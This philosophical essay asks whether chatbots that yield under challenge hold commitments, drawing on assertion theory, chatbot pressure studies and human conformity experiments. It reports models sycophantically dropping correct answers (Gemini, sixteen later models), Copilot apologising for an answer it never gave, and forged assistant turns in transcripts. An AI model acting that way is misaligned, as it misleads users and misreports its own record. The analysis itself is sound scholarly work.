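# Whether yielding under challenge shows that a language model holds no commitments

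## What it is to be committed to a claim, and two ways a model yields

Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Users often find that a chatbot gives way under very little pressure. It drops a correct answer because a user objects, even if the user gives no reason, or it apologises for a statement it never made. Some writers infer that nothing a language model says commits it to anything.

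Yielding under challenge can be read in two milder ways than as a lack of commitments. On the first reading, the model has poor epistemic character, meaning lasting bad tendencies in how it forms, holds and revises views. People who go along with a mistaken group have the same failing, and they still make claims. On the second, the model can't be faulted for accepting a false account of what it said in the past, because it often cannot check.

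A user asks a chatbot for 17 × 24 and gets the correct answer, 408. The user objects, "No, it is 418", and the chatbot agrees. In a separate conversation, a user's first message is "Last week you told me it was 398", and the chatbot apologises for the error, although it never gave that answer. Yielding, strictly, means giving up or reversing a claim after a challenge, whether or not the challenge supplied a good reason. The chatbot yields in this sense only in the first conversation. In the second, it has not yet made any claim about the product, but it accepts a false claim about what it said in the past.

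### Assertion and what it brings with it

To assert something is to state, claim or affirm that it is so. Many philosophers distinguish asserting from asking, ordering and guessing by the responsibility the speaker takes on. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, traces this idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1903 compared asserting with swearing an affidavit, which makes the signer liable to penalties if the statement is untrue. Peirce thought that speakers in ordinary conversation also risk a penalty, which is some loss of their reputation for truthfulness. In Robert Brandom's account, developed from 1983 onwards, someone who asserts a claim gives others a licence to build on it and takes on a duty to justify it when challenged.

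Standing to lose if a claim is false is a different burden from owing evidence for it. Shapiro gives the example of a man who, after some detective work, declares that he will eat his hat if Smith turns out not to be guilty. The man stands to lose if he is wrong, but if someone asks him for evidence against Smith, it is not clear that he owes any, or that "Just wait and you'll see" is a bad answer.

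Marsili keeps both burdens in *The definition of assertion*. *Accountability* is liability to criticism if the claim proves false. *Discursive responsibility* is the duty to respond to legitimate challenges by defending the claim (giving reasons, or pointing to someone whose word one relied on) or taking it back. Each can occur without the other. A man at a work dinner says of two absent colleagues, "I bet that they are in bed together". Asked how he knows, he can fairly reply that he was only guessing. But if it comes out that he knew of innocent reasons for their absence, the others may blame him for spreading a falsehood. The reverse happens in a debating exercise. Someone who agrees to argue, after Jonathan Swift, that eating children is commendable has to meet every challenge to the thesis, but it would be silly to criticize them for the thesis being false.

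A speaker who asserts a claim takes on assertoric commitment, which means being answerable for the claim's truth and having to defend or withdraw it under challenge. Marsili adds that commitment alone does not make an assertion. A person who says "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" has accepted the burdens without quite telling anyone that Socrates never existed. On the full definition, a speaker makes an assertion by uttering an expression with a certain content, presenting that content as true, and thereby becoming committed to it. A chatbot's "17 × 24 = 408" appears to meet the first two conditions, since the content is explicit and nothing marks it as a guess or a supposition, but it is disputed whether the chatbot thereby becomes committed to the claim.

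Marsili makes two refinements that bear on chatbots. The first is that accountability concerns what others may rightly do, whether or not they are able to do it. Someone who posts anonymously is committed even if nobody can reach them, because readers who found out who wrote the post could rightly blame that person. So the practical difficulty of penalising a chatbot does not settle whether it is committed. The comparison is limited, though, because an ordinary person wrote the anonymous post and readers could in principle find them, while it is unclear what the corresponding discovery would be for a chatbot. The second refinement concerns excuses. A medieval scholar who says, on the best evidence of the day, that the Sun goes round the Earth has asserted a falsehood but deserves no blame for it. This excuse presupposes that the scholar was responsible for the claim.

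### Challenging a claim and taking it back

For Brandom, a challenge must be an assertion incompatible with what the speaker said, so "No, it is 418" qualifies but "How do you know?" does not. Marsili reasonably finds this too narrow, since both remarks question the claim and create some expectation that the speaker will defend it. In the broader sense, a challenge is any conversational move that disputes a claim or asks for its grounds, whether or not the challenger gives a reason.

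Speakers don't have to keep answering every challenge indefinitely. Marsili distinguishes illegitimate challenges, where the speaker never owed a defence (nobody can sensibly ask whether "Eat the damn cake!" is true), from redundant ones, where the conversation has already settled the matter. If the chatbot had replied to "No, it is 418" by explaining that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which add up to 408, it would by most standards have met its responsibility to defend its answer. If the user then simply repeated "418", the chatbot would have nothing further to answer.

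The other way to meet a challenge is retraction, a speech act that takes back an earlier one and cancels the commitment it created. Not every apology meets the conditions for retraction. Until a speaker retracts, the commitment stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher John MacFarlane's formulation, on which a speaker must give grounds for an assertion unless they withdraw it or pass that duty to someone whose testimony they relied on. Speakers can also make a weaker commitment from the start by saying "I think it is 408" or "probably 408" instead of stating the bare equation.

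Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, argues that a speaker can retract a claim at the first challenge without breaking the rules. In Krabbe's example, Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter answers, "Well, maybe not." The exchange is thin but allowed, because it ends their difference of opinion, and Peter owes no argument for a claim he no longer maintains. Krabbe also holds that someone who never retracts, even against cogent arguments, is not a reasonable partner in discussion. Frequent or wanton retractions are a problem, however, because the other party needs to rely on what a speaker has granted in order to build a case. Krabbe therefore recommends attaching a small penalty to retraction, for example by making a speaker who withdraws one premise also give up the rest of the argument that depended on it.

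### Status, disposition, belief

The word "commitment" has at least three meanings in everyday use, and the debate about chatbots slides between them.

In the sense that matters for assertion, a commitment is a normative status that entitles others to hold the speaker to something. Shapiro is explicit that accounts of this kind explain commitment through the norms of a social practice and do not identify it with a mental state, an attitude or a practical disposition. Similarly, a debtor can owe money without being inclined to pay it.

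People also use "committed" to describe someone who is disposed to maintain a claim when challenged. This disposition comes in degrees. Sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, is also a disposition.

Finally, "committed to the view that p" can just mean "believes that p". Belief is different from normative status, since a liar is answerable for a claim he does not believe. An argument can also change someone's normative status without changing their beliefs. In *The importance of belief in argumentation*, Godden (2010) objects to theorists who treat a dispute as resolved once the parties' commitments have changed. Godden argues that the resolution is effective only if the new commitments outlast the argument and guide how people act afterwards, which requires their beliefs to change too. An arguer who concedes but then acts exactly as before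 has changed a commitment without changing the belief behind it.

The chatbot that gives up 408 at the first objection evidently has a weak disposition to stand by it, at least against that objection from that user. We can't tell from the reply alone whether the chatbot was ever answerable for 408, or whether anything in it that deserves to be called a belief has changed to 418.

### Keeping score

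Theorists of argument track the first kind of commitment with a *commitment store*, a running list of the claims each party to a dialogue is currently responsible for. Charles Hamblin built dialogue systems with such stores in 1970. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviewed systems that regulate dialogues in which participants try to resolve a difference of opinion by persuading one another. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) implemented Prakken's framework in software and used it to run 192 debates on British politics between people and language models in various pairings. Four of the framework's moves are enough here.

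| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asserts a proposition | Adds the proposition |
| Challenge ("why?") | Asks the other party to justify a proposition | None |
| Concede | Accepts a proposition that the other party put forward | Adds the proposition |
| Retract | Withdraws a proposition | Removes the proposition |

The software defines a challenge more strictly than ordinary usage does. It reserves the "why" move for requests for justification and treats attacks as claims, so it records "No, it is 418" as a claim by the user. If the chatbot then answers "You're right, it is 418", it has conceded. Read literally, the rules now add 418 to the chatbot's list but leave 408 there, because a concession only adds claims. To remove 408, the chatbot needs a further sentence, such as "I was wrong to say 408", though a human listener would infer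 the withdrawal without it. The rules show that giving in usually involves two acts, accepting the new claim and withdrawing the old one, and that a speaker can do one without the other.

A chatbot that changes its answer may be more or less committed to the new one. Krabbe distinguishes an assertion, which the speaker must defend on request, from a mere concession, which only allows the other side to use the point in argument. If Olga grants that the almanac is reliable because Peter asked her to, Peter cannot then demand her evidence. By the same rule, a chatbot that merely concedes that 17 × 24 equals 418 does not have to prove it, but it would if it asserted the result itself. Actual replies are often hard to classify as one or the other.

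In the framework that Robinson and colleagues adopt, each participant has internal beliefs and, separately, commitments that everyone can inspect. The store records only the commitments. The software maintains this list and, at each turn, adds it to the debating model's instructions alongside the full text of the debate so far. An ordinary chatbot has the text of its conversation but no such list.

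### How a chatbot takes its turn

When a user sends a message, the chat application puts together a single text, the *transcript*. It contains the operator's instructions, then every earlier turn of the conversation, labeled as the user's or the model's, and then the new message. The model produces a continuation, which the application displays as the reply and adds to the transcript. The application repeats this procedure for each new message. The model does not change between turns. Applications often store intermediate calculations to save time, but these derive from the same text and contain no independent record of events.

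So when the user objects to 408, the chatbot reads its earlier answer as a line of text under its own label, with no memory of multiplying. If the model wrote out its working before it answered, the application may or may not have kept that working in the transcript. In very long conversations, the application may also cut or summarise early turns. The transcript does not include other conversations. Some products have a memory feature that saves notes from past sessions or searches them, but this also works by inserting text for the model to read.

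A model can therefore encounter an earlier statement in three different situations. In the first conversation, the statement is a *real earlier turn*. The model produced "408", the label is accurate, and the evidence is in the transcript.

The statement may instead be a *forged turn*. Developers using a model through a programming interface can often write the list of turns themselves, so one of them could put "17 × 24 = 398" under the model's label. The false label would look exactly like a true one, so any clue to the forgery would have to come from the content or style of the words.

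The second conversation is a case of the third kind, a *report of another session*. No text carries the model's label, and the user only claims, in the user's own turn, that something happened in another session. Without a memory feature, the model cannot look that session up, and the report could be true, because language models sometimes get multiplication wrong. If the user had said "You told me 398 a minute ago", the model could have checked the transcript and found no earlier answer. A statement that the model did not produce is a *forged claim* whether someone plants it in the transcript or only reports it, but the means of detecting it differ greatly between the two cases.

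### Having said it and standing by it

When somebody brings up an earlier statement, people can dispute whether the speaker made it or whether it is true. Krabbe illustrates the first dispute with a quarrel that begins "You said so yourself!" and continues "No, I never said so", and he separates it from the problem of retraction. Denying that one said something is a factual claim about the record, whereas retracting a statement changes what the other party may count on from then on, and can happen even when everyone agrees about the record.

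*Accepting authorship* means agreeing that one said something. *Endorsement* means presenting a statement as true now, whoever first said it. In the second conversation, the chatbot could do both, neither, or either one alone. If it says "I'm sorry, I got that wrong last week; it is 408", it accepts authorship of 398 but declines to endorse it. If it says "I have no record of telling you that, but 398 is correct", it endorses the figure without accepting authorship. In the first conversation, nobody disputes who said 408, and the chatbot changes only which figure it endorses, from 408 to 418.

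An apology by itself is poor evidence on either point. "Sorry for the confusion" may admit a mistake, or it may only be polite. Under the rules that Robinson and colleagues use, a speaker can retract only a proposition they are committed to, and an attempt to retract any other proposition only declares that they are not committed to it. The chatbot never asserted 398, so even when it plainly admits "I was wrong to tell you 398", it removes nothing from its store of commitments. It does make a new, false claim about what happened last week.

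## The argument that yielding shows no commitment was held

Most writers have made only parts of the argument that yielding shows no commitment, each while asking a slightly different question. Piwek (2024) comes closest to the full argument in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, a short workshop paper on whether chatbots speak or only generate text.

On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, a speaker means something by intending to produce a belief in the audience, so a chatbot without intentions would mean nothing by what it says. Piwek considers this too convenient a reason to dismiss chatbots, since the training that turns a language model into a chatbot arguably gives it implicit goals, and some theorists doubt that intentions explain even what people say. Piwek instead uses Brandom's account, in which a speaker who asserts something must not contradict it later and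 can be asked to justify it. On this account, anyone can look for evidence of whether a chatbot holds commitments by challenging it and seeing how it responds.

Piwek asked two chatbots, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for the product of two large numbers and then challenged their answers. Gemini always conceded, even when the user was clearly wrong. GPT-4o offered each time to recompute for the sake of accuracy. Piwek calls both replies appropriate for a machine but "nothing like the behaviour of a speaker who cares about their contribution".

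Only Gemini yielded. GPT-4o recalculated when challenged, but neither defended its answer nor withdrew it. A person who had multiplied two long numbers would sensibly check the working once, but after getting the same result a few times, most people would say they had checked and stand by the answer. Each model responded in the same way regardless of the challenge's merit, and that fault supports the sceptical argument more than yielding does.

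The test is weak evidence. Piwek doesn't report the number of trials, and language models of that period often made mistakes when multiplying large numbers, so some deference to an objecting user made sense. The test is also dated, because it covers two products from mid-2024 that their makers have replaced several times.

### Harder tests on later models

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, put sixteen later models under much heavier pressure. Eight were available in October 2025, and the other eight were their successors in February 2026. The researchers challenged claims that few people would ever reconsider, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Each conversation contained twenty challenges. Some appealed to friendship and trust, and others raised general doubts about how a model could know anything,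 but none offered evidence against the claim being challenged. A model counted as giving in if it endorsed the false alternative or openly suspended judgement at any point in any of five runs.

Every model yielded at some point. Some newer models resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on earlier ones and yielded only to the philosophical doubts. These models typically accepted an abstract point about their own confidence, then applied it to ordinary facts, and finally dropped the claim.

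Sokol and colleagues conclude that the tested claims lack the protected position that core beliefs have in a human mind. This is much narrower than the claim that the models hold no commitments. They use "belief" and "commitment" interchangeably, so their result concerns how firmly a model keeps to a claim and doesn't settle whether the model is answerable for it. They tested no humans, and they grant that a model might be playing along, following instructions or losing track of what it had already conceded.

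Sokol and colleagues observed that the models kept their positions while they had a rebuttal and yielded when they had none, which is hard to reconcile with what Piwek observed. Sokol and colleagues count this as a failing, because someone with a core belief keeps it even when they can't answer an objection. By Brandom's standard, it seems closer to a virtue, since a speaker who can no longer justify a claim should consider withdrawing it.

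A model can also be judged to hold no commitments because it withdraws too little. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025 whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude opposed a ban, partly because such companions comfort lonely people. Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that the companions worsen mental health. Claude agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claim and make a ban easier to defend, but it treated the studies as hypothetical and never said that the earlier claim was false. Muhammad objects that the model describes what a revision would involve without making one. The objection is a little harsh, because the studies were hypothetical and a careful person might also have answered conditionally.

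The sceptics fault Gemini for withdrawing every time and Claude for never quite withdrawing. On a charitable reading, Piwek and Muhammad both want a response that fits the challenge, so a model could satisfy them by defending its claim when the objection is bad and, when the objection is good, plainly withdrawing the claim and sticking to that withdrawal afterwards.

Muhammad also considers the objection that people fail the same test, since they hedge, forget what they said and gloss over reversals. He replies that these are lapses within a practice that can repair them, because others can remind a person of what they said and hold them to the correction from then on. Muhammad argues that in Claude's case readers supply the continuity between answers, and that nothing binds the model itself.

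### Apologies without grounds

In the cases so far, the models gave up things they had said. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) reports a case in which a model gave up something it had not said. In October 2024 a user opened a session with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an answer it had given "the other day" was wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry to hear that, asked what the topic had been, and offered to provide correct information "this time".

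"Sorry to hear that" may be mere sympathy, but "this time" implies that Copilot had given wrong information before. Copilot therefore accepted the earlier answer as its own before it had been told what that answer was about. Magnus and colleagues do not say whether the earlier exchange took place, but nothing in the conversation indicated that it had.

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots tend to apologise because a user has expressed a grievance, whether or not it has any basis. They ask the reader to imagine a person who did the same, perhaps to smooth things over. Such apologies might still work as gestures of deference, but they could not repair a relationship after a real wrong, because they involve no recognition that a wrong took place. In an earlier draft, they added that the chatbot is worse off than this person, since it does not even want to smooth things over, but they left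 that remark out of the revised text.

Their argument is about apology, and they are careful not to extend its conclusion to assertion. An apology, they say, is something a speaker does to another person, like an umpire's call, so it requires a social standing that stating a fact may not. They say it also requires attitudes about oneself, which a system does not acquire by repeating other people's first-person language. They doubt that chatbots have beliefs, though they acknowledge that Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think the underlying models probably have something belief-like. Their argument leaves open the possibility that a chatbot could assert that 17 × 24 is 408 but be incapable of apologising for it.

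The philosopher Fintan Mallory has proposed that users treat a chatbot's statements as assertions in a kind of make-believe. Magnus and colleagues compare this to using Orion's belt to find a star, where pretending there is a hunter directs attention to something real. They accept for the sake of argument that make-believe assertions can be useful in this way, because a reliable chatbot's statements tell the user about the world. Make-believe apologies tell the user nothing if the chatbot apologises whether or not it has made a mistake. But Magnus and colleagues concede that if a chatbot apologised more for graver mistakes, and rebuffed demands for an apology when it had made no mistake, the user could learn from its reply whether anything had gone wrong and how badly.

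Despite this concession, Magnus and colleagues deny that such a chatbot would feel remorse or take responsibility. But they have identified a behaviour whose absence counts against today's chatbot apologies, and a developer could add that behaviour.

Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) made a blunter version of the argument in the popular press. It objected to news reports that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had "apologised" after generating a sexualised image of two young girls. Grok had written a heartfelt apology when a user asked for one, and it wrote a defiant non-apology when other users asked for that. This is weaker evidence than the Copilot case, because Grok's users had asked for a piece of writing, and a human ghostwriter would also produce either text on request without taking a position. Copilot's user had made a complaint, and Copilot answered in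 its own voice.

### A speaker with nothing to lose

In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 15 February, Deb Roy (2026) reaches a similar verdict without relying on yielding. Roy, who directs the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, starts from the forces that ordinarily tie speech to consequences: social sanction, legal penalty and loss of reputation. In the passage that MIT News reproduces, Roy says that these forces presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say". Roy argues that a language model provides no such agent, so its speech lacks the stakes that human speech ordinarily has.

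Roy's argument applies Peirce's comparison of assertion to an affidavit to the chatbot. If asserting means putting oneself at risk, then something with no future to put at risk cannot assert. In Marsili's terms, Roy's point concerns accountability and Piwek's test concerns discursive responsibility. A chatbot that calmly defended its answer of 408 against every bad objection would pass Piwek's test and still have nothing to lose in Roy's sense.

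Roy later placed the responsibility on people, calling in an October 2026 interview for accountability and "answerability" in civic communication even when people use AI to write the text (Dizikes, 2026, *Q&A*).

### The weak form

The pieces fit together into two arguments of very different strength. The simpler one runs on frequency:

1. A speaker who is committed to a claim keeps to it under challenge, unless the challenge gives a good reason to drop it.
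2. Language models often drop claims under challenges that give no good reason.
3. So, on those occasions, the models were not committed to what they had claimed.
4. A model produces the claims that it keeps, or that nobody challenges, in the same way as the claims that it drops.
5. So nothing that a language model says commits it.

If "committed" describes a disposition to maintain a claim, the opening premise is nearly a truism, but the conclusion is then only that models are not steadfast. To support a conclusion about who is answerable for what, the premise would have to be that nobody can owe a defence of a claim without being inclined to give one. But people can owe money without being inclined to repay it, and the same seems true of owing a defence. Krabbe's Peter was committed to his remark about the skating weather until he withdrew it.

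How often a model yields is a poor basis for the argument. If a model yields without good reason four times in ten, it stands firm six times in ten, and these rates don't establish which behavior shows whether it holds commitments. The claim about how models produce their output is meant to settle this but cannot do so alone. A timid person also produces the opinions they abandon and the opinions they keep by the same mental processes, and nobody infers that timid people assert nothing.

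### The strong form

The better argument drops frequency and looks for *insensitivity*:

1. A party to a conversation can hold commitments only if two things make a difference to which claims it defends, withdraws and owns: what it has actually said, and the merits of what others say against it.
2. Language models give way to challenges whatever their merits.
3. Language models own claims that they never made as readily as claims that they did make.
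4. So neither what a model has said nor the merits of a challenge makes a difference to what it defends, withdraws and owns.
5. So language models hold no commitments.

A chatbot that fits this description exactly might say that 17 × 24 is 408, agree when the user says 418, and agree again when the user says that 408 was right after all. If the user then complained that it said 398 last week, it would apologise for that too. Anyone keeping this chatbot's commitment store could fill in each change from the user's messages without reading the replies. The store would record what the user wanted at each moment, and the chatbot would not be held to anything in it.

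The strong form of the argument avoids the objection that timid people also yield but still hold commitments. A timid person gives way too often, but usually gives way sooner to a good objection than to a silly one, and will normally protest if told that they said something outlandish last week. Their lapses are exceptions to a pattern of responding correctly, and according to the strong form, the model has no such pattern.

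The argument depends on the forged claims. If the chatbot says "I was wrong about that" just as readily when it never made the claim, then saying so is no sign that it had a commitment to retract. With only real earlier turns, a defender of the chatbot could reply that it was committed to 408 and then retracted it, however feebly, so the yielding is itself evidence of a commitment.

Few of these steps appear in the sources in quite this form.

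| Step | Sense of "commitment" it needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: a committed speaker keeps to a claim | Disposition, though the conclusion needs normative status | Reconstruction; Sokol and colleagues hold a version limited to core beliefs |
| Weak: models often yield without good reason | None, because it describes behaviour | Piwek on Gemini; Sokol and colleagues on later models |
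| Weak: models produce kept and dropped claims in the same way | None, because it describes how models work | Reconstruction |
| Strong: commitment requires sensitivity to merits and to one's own record | Normative status | Piwek requires sensitivity to others' assessment; the part about the record adapts Muhammad |
| Strong: models yield whatever the merits | None, because it describes behaviour | Generalised from Piwek on Gemini |
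| Strong: models own forged claims as readily as real ones | None, because it describes behaviour | Extended from Magnus and colleagues, who say only that chatbots apologise with or without grounds |
| Both: models hold no commitments | Normative status | Reconstruction; Piwek denies that the tested models behave like speakers, and Muhammad comes nearest |

### Where the strong form can fail

The strong form of the argument depends on sweeping factual claims, so a single model that yields selectively is a counterexample. Gemini in 2024 may have yielded regardless of the merits of the challenge. The newer models that Sokol and colleagues tested were selective, rejecting some kinds of pressure and giving way to others. How often and how selectively current models yield is an empirical question.

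Even the examples that Magnus and colleagues collected are mixed. In one, a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model says that it cannot provide links to its sources, citing copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse them. When the user objects that these excuses make no sense, the chatbot says that it has no insight into the reasons for the policy and should not have made those claims. This appears to be a retraction, since the chatbot had made the claims, the objection was fair, and the chatbot specified exactly what it was taking back.

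The claim that models accept forged statements as their own *as readily* as real ones needs a comparison that none of these writers made. Copilot's reply shows that one chatbot accepted one unsupported report. Supporting the claim would require matched cases, some with real earlier statements and some with invented ones. A fair comparison would also have to consider that a forged turn carries the model's own label, so any careful reader of the transcript might accept it.

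The premise that commitment requires sensitivity would be open to dispute even if all the facts supported the sceptic. People do apply something like it. Nobody thinks a two-year-old who says yes to every question has agreed to anything, apparently because the child's answer does not depend on the question. But the premise makes a normative status depend on the capacities of whoever bears it, and on accounts like Marsili's, accountability concerns what others may rightly do. A shop whose assistant refunds everyone still owes refunds to customers who bought faulty goods, because its debts depend on what it sold, however careless the assistant is. The comparison supports the view that a chatbot has commitments only if something is related to the chatbot's claims as the shop is to its sales, and Roy denies that anything in a language model is.

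## The argument that yielding shows only poor epistemic character

People also drop correct answers under pressure and accept false accounts of what they said. A student who has worked out that 17 × 24 is 408 may still say 418 because everyone else did. We might call the student spineless, but we wouldn't conclude that the student never claims anything. The criticism makes sense only if the student had an answer and failed to stand by it.

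On this reading, a chatbot that gives up 408 at the first objection has a similar fault. It became answerable for a claim by making it, then handled that commitment badly, so its yielding is evidence about its epistemic character. Much of the support for this reading comes from experiments on ordinary people whose behavior looks, at first sight, about as bad as anything Piwek got from Gemini.

### Asch's line experiments

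The best-known experiments are those Solomon Asch reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Each participant, a male college student, joined a group of usually seven to nine others for what he thought was a test of visual judgement. The students looked at a line and took turns saying which of three other lines matched its length. The others were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they all gave the same wrong answer. The participant answered next to last, after hearing nearly all of them. The errors were easy to see, ranging from three quarters of an inch to an inch and three quarters. Nobody argued with the participant or acted surprised when he disagreed.

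The 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of these comparisons, while 37 students who judged the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Participants varied widely, with 29 never going along with the group and six doing so every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how social psychologists present human nature, criticizes the usual retellings for stressing the conformity and playing down the two thirds of answers that were independent.

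*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) also describes the effects of changing the size of the opposition or giving the participant an ally. The table combines these results with those from the longer 1956 study.

| Situation | Participants' wrong answers on the critical comparisons |
|---|---|
| Judging without a group (control) | 0.7% |
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
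| Main experiment, usually seven to nine opponents | 36.8% |
| Majority opposed, but one other person answers truthfully | About a quarter of the rate without an ally |
| Majority speaks aloud, participant writes his answers | 12.5% |

When the ally went over to the majority after six comparisons, the participant's errors rose to roughly the level of someone who had never had an ally. The figure for written answers comes from only 14 people, and their answers were not fully private, because all but one assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. Even so, the drop suggests that much of the conformity in the main experiment came from having to disagree out loud.

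The interviews that Asch's team held immediately after the experiment matter more to the question of commitment than the rates of yielding do. Participants gave the same wrong answer for different reasons. Some had decided that the group must be right. Others saw the lines correctly but gave the wrong number so as not to look odd. A very few seemed not to know that they had conformed. Other participants thought the group was probably right but kept reporting what they saw, because the experimenter had asked them to. One of them, aged 18, went along with the group only once in 12 comparisons, though he said that, given the others' opinions, he would have to call himself wrong. How firmly a person sticks to an answer evidently doesn't always match how confident they are in it.

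When the interviewers showed some of the same cards again to participants who had conformed often, those participants matched the lines correctly. But among the 58 people who answered a question about how often they had gone against their own first choice, nearly everyone who had conformed underestimated it, by four answers on average. Several who had followed the group ten times remembered doing so about twice.

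Asch's experiment is a poor match for the chatbot's case in one respect. His participants heard the majority first, so one who conformed had usually never stated the right answer and, strictly speaking, did not yield. His answer contradicted what he saw, whereas the chatbot that moves from 408 to 418 takes back what it said. Still, his wrong answer was a claim, and everyone treated it as one. The experimenter recorded it under his name and later asked him to explain it. A man who had conformed on all 12 comparisons told the interviewer that he was "a little ashamed" of himself, which would be strange if he thought he had not claimed anything.

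The effect has been replicated beyond American students of the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with five accomplices in each group and 202 usable participants, most of them women. Participants gave wrong answers in 33% of the critical comparisons. In a second condition, which paid an extra Swiss franc for every correct answer, the rate fell to 25%, so most of the effect remained.

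Franzen and Mader then asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, again after the accomplices had answered aloud. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the accomplices said the opposite. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. A listener would ordinarily hold these participants to the political opinions they stated, although many would have said the reverse in different company.

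### Accepting words one never said

The strong form of the sceptical argument relies more on forged claims than on dropped answers, and psychologists have forged people's claims too. In the first experiments of this kind, reported in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, presented the rejected face as the chosen one and asked the participant to explain the choice. People gave reasons for a choice they had not made, which the researchers call *choice blindness*.

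In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) swapped moral opinions instead of faces. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The questionnaire was on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When the participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of those statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

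Participants corrected about 47% of the reversed answers, either on the spot or when the experimenter later asked whether anything had seemed wrong. They accepted the rest, and 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Many then argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. People who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than the others. Participants noticed reversals of extreme ratings more often, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals where they had chosen 1 or 9.

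These participants accepted as their own an opinion they had never expressed, and many also endorsed it. Their behaviour counts against any argument that treats such acceptance as a sign that the speaker makes no real claims. The researchers are fairly sceptical and ask in what sense attitudes can be real if people fail to notice that someone has reversed them. But that question is about how firmly people hold attitudes. It does not follow that the person who marked a 9 expressed no opinion, or that a friend who overheard it would be wrong to bring it up later.

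How often people accept a forgery varies widely with the method. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports a study in which participants corrected 61% of their altered answers, although 72% of participants missed at least one of their three. *Depolarizing American voters* reports two experiments on political surveys, with correction rates of 12% in one, which used a version of the conjuring trick, and 41% in the other. One explanation in the paper for the lower rate is that nobody expects the answers on a paper form to change, so people reason, probably unconsciously, that they filled in the form and the answers must be theirs.

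That reasoning is sensible, because it is not weak to trust a mark in one's own handwriting on a page that has never left one's sight. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a forged turn, a message it did not write that is presented as its own. Accepting that message may not be a fault of character either.

The user who says "Last week you told me it was 398" offers only a report, and the closer human case is a false confession. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996) had students type letters read aloud to them, after warning them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer crashed anyway, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. Every student was innocent and at first denied it. Kassin and Kiechel varied the typing speed and whether an accomplice claimed to have seen the student press the key.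 Overall, 69% of the students signed a confession, 28% came to believe they were guilty, judging by what they told someone else afterwards, and 9% invented supporting details. Confessions were most common when the typing was fast and the accomplice claimed to be a witness.

These students confessed to an act rather than a statement, but they still took responsibility, on another person's word, for something they had not done. They needed more persuading than Copilot, which accepted the blame as soon as the user complained. The students first denied the act, and many confessed only after a false witness had spoken against them.

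### What servility and lack of firmness presuppose

Robert Roberts and Jay Wood (2007), in *Intellectual Virtues*, describe *firmness* as the virtue of holding one's views with the right degree of tenacity. A rigid thinker, like Krabbe's arguer who never retracts, keeps those views whatever the evidence, while a thinker with too little firmness gives them up when nothing has counted against them.

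*Servility* is a related fault with a different source. *Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly, Baehr and colleagues, 2017) describes humble people as paying proper attention to their intellectual limitations and owning them, which includes admitting mistakes and deferring to others who know more. Servile people are so preoccupied with what they might have got wrong that they defer when they don't need to. Asch interviewed a man who closely fits this description. He had poor physical coordination and had come to expect to do badly on practical tests. On ten comparisons he gave the group's answer because he assumed that the others saw better than he did, although the lines often still looked the same to him as they had before the others spoke.

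Both faults presuppose that the person has views, since nobody can be too quick to abandon an opinion they never had. The servile man was servile because he could see which line matched and set his judgement aside. If he had closed his eyes and repeated the last number he heard, the interviewer might have called him lazy or uncooperative, but he would have had no judgement of his own to undervalue.

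In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that systems like ChatGPT have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the same point about other human failings. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks, presupposes beliefs. The sunk cost fallacy, continuing a bad project because of what one has already spent on it, presupposes desires and intentions. So psychologists who document these failings are studying how minds work, and their results are not evidence that people lack minds.

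But the presupposition also limits what the character reading can prove. If servility requires views, then calling a chatbot servile assumes that it has some, which the sceptic denies. The human experiments can't settle whether it does, because everyone agreed beforehand that Asch's participants had views. They do refute the first premise of the weak form of the sceptical argument, that a committed speaker keeps to a claim unless someone gives a good reason to drop it, since many committed speakers yield without one. So yielding alone doesn't show that a chatbot lacks commitments, but a defender who says it has them needs some other reason to think so.

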